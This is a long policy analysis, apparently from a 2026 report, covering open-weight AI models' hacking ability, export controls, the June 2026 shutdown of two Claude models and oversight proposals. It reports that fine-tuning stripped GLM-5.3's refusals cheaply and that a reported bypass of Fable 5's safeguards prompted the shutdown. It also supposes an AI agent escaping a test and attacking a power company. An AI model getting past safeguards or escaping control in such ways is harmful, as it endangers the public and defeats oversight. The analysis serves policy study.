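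Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this comparison. But CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If the comparison with Mythos Preview is right, Project Glasswing's defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a similar model. Based on the average lag of Chinese models, they would have expected about two months more.

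Better safeguards would have helped only a little. According to the House report, $4,400 of work cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. That cost might deter a casual attacker, but a criminal group could recover it from one victim. The report's example of actual harm is a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

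### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Since users can strip out a model's refusals, a developer might try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and released as open weights in November. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and, unusually, published scores for versions trained with and without it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores, which come from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

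| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing much of the model's hacking material doubled the share of hacking tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released version still completed more than twice as many tasks as K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. It kept 47.7 points of the full version's 57.2-point gain over K3, or about five-sixths.

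This is probably because most of the skill comes from programming, as it did with Mythos Preview. Someone who thoroughly understands how a program manages memory already has most of the knowledge needed to break it, even if they have never read about an attack. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and Moonshot could hardly have removed its coding ability without ruining the product.

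Moonshot was also limited in what it could remove because the base model had already been trained. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so anything the base had learned about hacking from trillions of tokens of web text was presumably still there. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the text before pre-training began, and their models were hard to retrain. Moonshot's missing 9.5 points would probably be easier to restore, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can train the model further on exploits.

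Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and by its own figures it succeeded. Its released model scored 81 per cent, below DeepSeek's, which anyone could already download, while the full version would have set a record for open models. The marginal risk was therefore small, at least compared with the other models available that month. Removing the material seems worthwhile by that standard, since Moonshot lost little by it, but it can't make a very good programming model safe to give to criminals.

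### From monitoring to export control and back

American officials first considered open weights when the leading open models were American. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded in July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it advised the government to gather evidence, watch for warning signs and keep the ability to act.

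The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new entry on the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when a better model was freely available.

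*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption because it left most open development outside the controls. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the rule appeared, which made the criticism look prescient. The exemption makes sense if the purpose was to stop theft and quiet transfers of secret weights, because a licence can govern a transfer to a data centre in Dubai but not a file already on thousands of computers. An American export rule also couldn't have made DeepSeek keep its own weights private.

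BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster noted. By then the Trump administration had spent more than a year encouraging American companies to release open models. Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

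Some officials wanted to go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and others proposed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on, so it would lose business if those models disappeared.

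### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at chokepoints that the technology has to pass through and a government can control. Most of the useful chokepoints come before a model is published.

Kimi K3 may have passed through two of them. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that it had also distilled Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The United States already had a rule against using the chips, and Anthropic had one against the distillation, so if both accusations are true, better enforcement would have done more than a new control on weights.

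Restricting access to chips is a much weaker control once a model's weights are public. K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, so they fit on eleven H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on three. A state that wants to run ten thousand copies still needs many chips, but a criminal can rent three H200s by the hour in almost any country, including the United States.

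Washington could also pressure the American websites and cloud companies that distribute the models. Law-abiding businesses would then find the models less convenient and use them less, which would reduce dependence on them. This would do little about misuse, because Chinese sites carry the same files and anyone who already has a copy can share it. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which would end open access without stopping misuse in the United States.

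### Are weights speech?

A rule requiring a licence to publish would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was speech. It later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

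Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is uncertain whether the First Amendment argument for protecting source code extends to weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way, and no person chose them individually. But researchers publish weights so others can study them, and courts have protected many things that people need a machine to read.

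Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and the court must rule promptly. A scheme built this way would be slower and more expensive for the government, but a judge would be less likely to strike it down during an emergency.

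Chinese companies can't claim First Amendment rights for what they publish in China, but Americans have some right to receive it. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The items held back included a copy of the *Peking Review*. A ban on downloading Qwen would invite the same challenge, though the government could reply that it was restricting a hacking tool rather than an opinion. Rules on what federal agencies and their contractors may use are much easier to defend in court, because the government is choosing its own suppliers.

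### The case for openness

The House report itself documents the benefit of competition from Chinese models. Companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. If Congress banned them, Airbnb would presumably pay more to an American developer, and smaller companies might go without a model.

Open weights also let researchers work without a developer's permission. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it onto its own servers, whereas it examines the leading American models under agreements with their developers. Researchers who want to know why a model refuses a request, or how to remove dangerous knowledge from it, need to inspect and modify its internals.

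For defenders, an open model partly makes up for the limited access to programmes like Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems. A water utility that Anthropic never invited can use it to look for flaws in its code without sending that code to a foreign company. Finding flaws helps only if defenders can fix them, which open-source maintainers were already struggling to do.

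Poorer countries get models they can adapt to local languages and run without a foreign supplier's permission. The largest models are available to them mainly in principle, because eleven H200 chips at $30,000 each would cost $330,000, more than many universities could spend. Smaller models that run on a laptop probably matter more to a school in Malawi.

Hedlin accepts much of this case and wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for developers, which normally protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. American models would reduce dependence on China, and buyers could more easily find out how they were trained. But they would not reduce misuse unless they were also worse at hacking, because somebody could remove their safeguards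 about as cheaply as they removed GLM-5.3's. A safe harbour could require developers to do as Moonshot did and keep each new model's hacking score below that of the best model already public. That limit would rise whenever a developer outside the scheme released a model with a higher score.

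## The June 2026 order against two Claude models, and plans for federal oversight

In June 2026 the US government, using export law, caused Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. A developer can switch off a closed model in an evening because it runs on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

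### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Its origins go back to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking. Most of the order concerns computer defence. It requires agencies to secure federal systems and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first.

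Section 3 covers the testing of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen their defences.

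Developers can decline all of this. Under section 3(c), the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could leave gaps if a major developer refused to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

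The threshold concerns only hacking, so the criteria would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

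Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the letter. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

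Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to stop every foreigner from using a product.

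Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American customers.

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him citing "significant progress" in daily talks with the company. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that it left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 came back first although it has fewer safeguards. A short list of known organisations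 is much easier to keep track of than the general public.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to check requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government research. Officials got most of what a mandatory testing law might have required of Anthropic, but only as promises from one company.

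### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to let only a small group of approved partners have the model first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

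OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it announced a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

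The limits lasted about two weeks. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the model would be generally available the next day. A White House official disputed that the government had cleared it, saying "No such permission is required or granted". That accurately describes the executive order, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that, by the administration's account, had refused a request, so it had good reason to treat its own request as more than advice.

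The executive order called for a testing framework by 1 August. Officials showed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August and said they would not publish it. The tests and the threshold are classified. The framework itself isn't, but an official quoted by The Next Web said this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

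The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but excludes open ones, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Mitchell reported in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that officials were considering adding open-weight models. Excluding open models fits the administration's wish to encourage American ones, and the best closed models are still more capable. But review is less useful for closed models than for open ones, because a developer can still fix a closed model or turn it off after release.

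Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain government records on the oversight of frontier models (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who must be told what, how long a review lasts and how a company can dispute the result.

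### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods. To justify the June directive, the Commerce Department would have to show that the models were items it could control and that letting someone use one over the internet counted as exporting it.

The letter cited two powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the public evidence of the models' hacking ability gives a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the letter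 applied equally to people in countries outside that group, such as Canada.

A model's weights are the easiest part to fit into export-control law, and the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule tried to control them. If the weights are controlled, a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with them is probably receiving controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that this reading would bar some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

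Ordinary users never receive the weights. When the programmer in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's servers do the calculation and send back text. Under the same BIS opinions that had made it legal to rent out chips abroad, using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it.

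For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian employee, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether answering a prompt is a "release" in this sense. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily enough, and neither is a theoretical chance of access. A person who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights, code or design.

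The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. Its lawyers could cite Anthropic, which has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program (object code) to something like its source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is a good guide to how a court might read the rule, but it understates the practical problem, because distillation has become much more useful to competitors than most such reverse engineering. Even so, distillation takes thousands or millions of exchanges, so the risk of it would support limits on heavy or suspicious use better than a ban that covers even a single question from a user in Toronto.

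Rozenshtein suggests another legal argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be technology, and sending it abroad would clearly release it. This theory works for particular dangerous answers but doesn't cover a recipe or a corrected spreadsheet, so the department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The letter named the models without making that distinction or specifying which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

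Anthropic might have had a defence in the exception for software already widely available to the public. This looks weaker than its other arguments, because it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue both that users never receive the model and that it has already distributed the model to them.

Other laws fit no better. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well count as such. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could instead publish a temporary control, with technical limits that apply to every developer. OpenAI and Google would then have known which limits applied to them, though BIS would still have had to explain why remote use was an export.

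Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that no statute allowed the directive and that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of such economic importance. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No court has therefore ruled on those arguments, and the department could send another such letter. The government's case seems sound for controlling weights but weak for controlling all use by foreigners. BIS itself avoided calling remote use an export in its November rule on rented chips.

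### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's reasons for holding back Mythos Preview in April. Fable 5 was built on a model of the same class, so the public's protection depended on its safeguards. If officials learn that those safeguards may have failed, they have to decide what to do before they know how bad the failure is. Customers lose some weeks of service if a shutdown turns out to be a mistake, but a later correction can't restore stolen data or a wrecked hospital network. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), Loveless, an export lawyer, describes this as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

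David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the reported bypass gave access to "the operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

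Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company said that it had received only verbal evidence and that the bypass exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested this and reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker could have used another model.

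Anthropic's account has considerable but incomplete outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had seen the findings as saying that the questions were ones "normal defenders would ask". Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't properly compare the two accounts. Based on the public evidence, demanding a quick repair would have been reasonable, but a worldwide shutdown was not.

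The argument for acting before knowing the facts also gets weaker each day a suspension lasts. It can justify a weekend's suspension while engineers reproduce the reported problem, but it is a weaker justification for the more than eighteen days that Fable 5 stayed off.

The industry has no agreed scale for how bad a bypass is, which is part of the difficulty. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill an attacker needs and how easily people can find it. Officials could use it to decide whether a bypass needs a repair or a shutdown. Developers shouldn't write the scale alone, though, because a low score saves them money.

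The order was so broad that it also cut off allied governments, some of which had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in important systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week earlier Trump had issued a memorandum meant to ensure that no supplier could disable an AI system on which the American military relied. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it "baffling" that Washington would loosen chip controls on China and then deny a model to its allies.

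William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in an earlier administration, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that loose controls let enemies obtain useful technology, but strict ones reduce the income that American companies spend on their next products. Strict controls also encourage foreign buyers to find or build substitutes, as happened with satellites and encryption. In 2026 those buyers could turn to Chinese open-weight models. Reinsch doesn't think a technical fix would settle the matter permanently.

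### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many people doubted that the order was only about a software flaw. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by calling the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually associated with foreign suppliers, and Anthropic went to court over it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". After the June order Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote that each day proved he had been right to throw the company out.

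Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. This is the strongest evidence of retaliation, especially since Anthropic says OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do what worried the government.

There is also evidence against it. Amazon, whose report started the affair, competes with Anthropic but is also one of its largest investors and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little to gain from a long shutdown. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, although the Pentagon dispute continued. It also asked OpenAI, with which it was on good terms, to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials most likely had a real security worry and gave Anthropic less time and trust than they would have given a company they liked. Nobody outside the government can confirm this without the records that Protect Democracy is suing for.

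Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering". Two days before the order, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he had asked for a law with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", whereas the order came in a private letter on a Friday afternoon.

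### What Congress might do instead

On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised questions about what it called "a significant new application" of export powers. Several senators later asked the administration about the secret framework. In Congress, the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the power to restrict a model.

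Anthropic also had a draft AI safety bill, which it had been circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), a story on The Next Web, reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the fullest plan for a new federal body. The table compares it with the executive order, Anthropic's draft and what the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants from Congress.

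| Plan | Who would test | Who could stop a model | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the order, though Commerce used export law | None in the order |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators, who would not need a licence | The government, through a court | It must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Rasser | A new agency and accredited outside evaluators | The agency, temporarily | Outside validation, written findings within 30 days and court review |
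| Center for American Progress | Left for Congress to decide | The president, temporarily | Public disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress |

Congress would first have to decide which models to cover. The secret framework leaves out open-weight models, while the Center for American Progress wants the limits on government power to also protect the developers of those models. Rasser would apply the same process to every developer whose model raises comparable security questions. A law that named only hacking could miss the next worrying ability, which might be in biology. A compute threshold would be easier to apply but would miss efficient models such as Kimi K2.5.

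Testing would need much more money. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. Anthropic spends more than that on computing and infrastructure in a day. The company has offered computing power and staff to help officials test its models. The government should probably accept the expertise, but a regulator that has to borrow equipment from the company it is testing will find it hard to be strict.

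Anthropic's draft would let evaluators work without a licence, which would make it easier for new testing companies to start but would also let developers look for a lenient one. Rasser would address that risk by accrediting several competing evaluators, funding the agency from taxes rather than industry fees, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry.

The plans differ most on the government's power to block a model. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block one that outside assessment found to present "unacceptable risks". Under the October draft, the government would have to meet a much harder test and persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It could almost never do so before release, when a model hasn't yet harmed anyone and the only evidence is test results. On the public evidence, the June order would have fallen far short of that standard.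 A court hearing protects a company from a hostile minister, but Congress could keep the hearing and require the government to prove a serious risk instead of an imminent one.

Rasser would give the agency milder remedies, so that it didn't have to choose between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown. It could order a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow bypass, limit access and require better record-keeping for a moderate risk of misuse, and issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim. Testing a whole system takes months, but the agency would only be checking one reported problem against tests it had already done. Anthropic and its partners could compare the reported results with those of other models, so a well-equipped agency could probably have done the same in June within a week of the shutdown.

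### What would happen to state law

The executive order doesn't change California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. A president can't repeal a state law, and the order's voluntary scheme imposes no duties that could conflict with one. Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption.

Developers want a single national rule. They argue that a company shouldn't have to report the same accident to several authorities with different deadlines, and that one large state can set policy for the whole country. National security is also a federal responsibility, and states have no agency like the NSA to test models on classified systems. Trump has also argued for national rules.

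Opponents reply that Congress may override the state laws and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI rules from a budget bill. States have acted while Congress hasn't, and their laws at least require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If a federal law covered only voluntary testing for hacking, overriding the state laws would leave the public with less protection.

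The wording of the override therefore matters as much as whether there is one. Congress could set a minimum and let states demand more. It could override only state rules on the testing and release of frontier models, or use broader wording that might also affect laws on fraud, privacy or children's chatbots. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, and after it leaked the company admitted that its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The fairest bargain would probably replace a state duty only where federal law imposes an equivalent one and somebody enforces it. Companies would avoid duplicate paperwork, and nobody could use a weak federal law to get rid of stronger state ones.

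### For and against licensing

In a licensing system, a developer needs the government's approval before releasing a model. Neither California nor New York requires such approval. The US government says it has no licensing system either, but critics on the left and right say it has created one in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

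Supporters of a formal system say it would improve on this. A law could set deadlines, require written reasons and let a company appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. A formal system would also move the decision to before release, when no customer depends on the model. Rasser argues that businesses can plan for a 30-day review but not for an order that cuts them off in the middle of their work. He thinks foreign buyers might even prefer models that had passed a respected American test, just as federal agencies prefer approved cloud services.

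The June events support the argument for clear rules better than the argument for a licence. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable 5 before its launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved its release. The reported bypass still became known within three days. A licence issued on 8 June would not have prevented that, so any system would also need a fair way to handle problems found after release.

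Opponents worry about delay. If a 30-day review delayed every American release by the full 30 days, it would use up about a seventh of the average seven-month lead over Chinese models. Rasser answers that most of the review could run alongside the testing developers already do. That is plausible for Anthropic or OpenAI, which test their models for weeks, but less so for a smaller company without a large safety team. Delay also affects defenders, who can't use a new model to repair their software until the model is approved.

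They also fear that large developers would come to control the regulator and use it against newcomers. Rasser replies that the present arrangement is worse. He writes that in June a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown, with no independent check or public record. He is right about June, but companies could keep lobbying a permanent agency for as long as it existed. Short terms, public findings and a law that expires unless Congress renews it would reduce the danger but not remove it.

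The Center for American Progress is more worried about the president. An administration that decides in secret who gets early access could favour its own party before an election, or delay one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. It could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of approval. These cases are hypothetical, but the secret framework offers no obvious protection against them. A licensing law with the same secrecy would make such abuse easier, because companies could no longer refuse to take part.

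Even a well-run licensing system would have large gaps. It would not reach Chinese developers, whose open-weight models Americans could still download. A licence for release also doesn't cover a model that its developer is still testing or using internally, though thieves might steal it at that stage. The case for a licence is therefore strongest for the few closed models clearly ahead of anything the public can already get. For them, a month's review might give defenders time to prepare. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, holding back the American one mostly inconveniences law-abiding customers.

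## US–China talks and proposals for international limits

Neither the United States nor China can bind developers in the other country with its own laws, so a limit on both would need an agreement between their governments. President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at summits in September and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about accidents, but did not agree on any limits.

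### What the two governments agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. During the visit Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

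Both governments put this in writing. It is the seventh of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the White House fact sheet uses almost the same words. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list calls it AI throughout. Although the name hardly matters, the mismatch is a reason to be careful with agreements that only one side has announced.

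Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A channel could still be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might mistake this for a US military attack, and a quick call could correct that. But officials might hesitate to call, because doing so would reveal that the company had lost control of its agent.

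On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The article does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. At the wider Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

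Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much weaker rule. It could allow a drone to pick its own target in a trench, which is a military decision but hardly a major action. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

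Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but firmer agreement in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's stated position

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that AI should always remain under human control. It opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries that hold back other countries' AI.

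In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same day, gives the United Nations the central role in setting rules and stresses help for developing countries. China would have more influence in such bodies than in a group of American allies.

Chinese officials object to supply-chain barriers selectively. China restricts exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, and it kept hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the mainland. But its statements on human control have been consistent for three years, which gives American negotiators a starting point. The main gap is that neither document contains a proposal to cap training compute or an offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

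### A treaty to cap training runs

The most detailed draft of such a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

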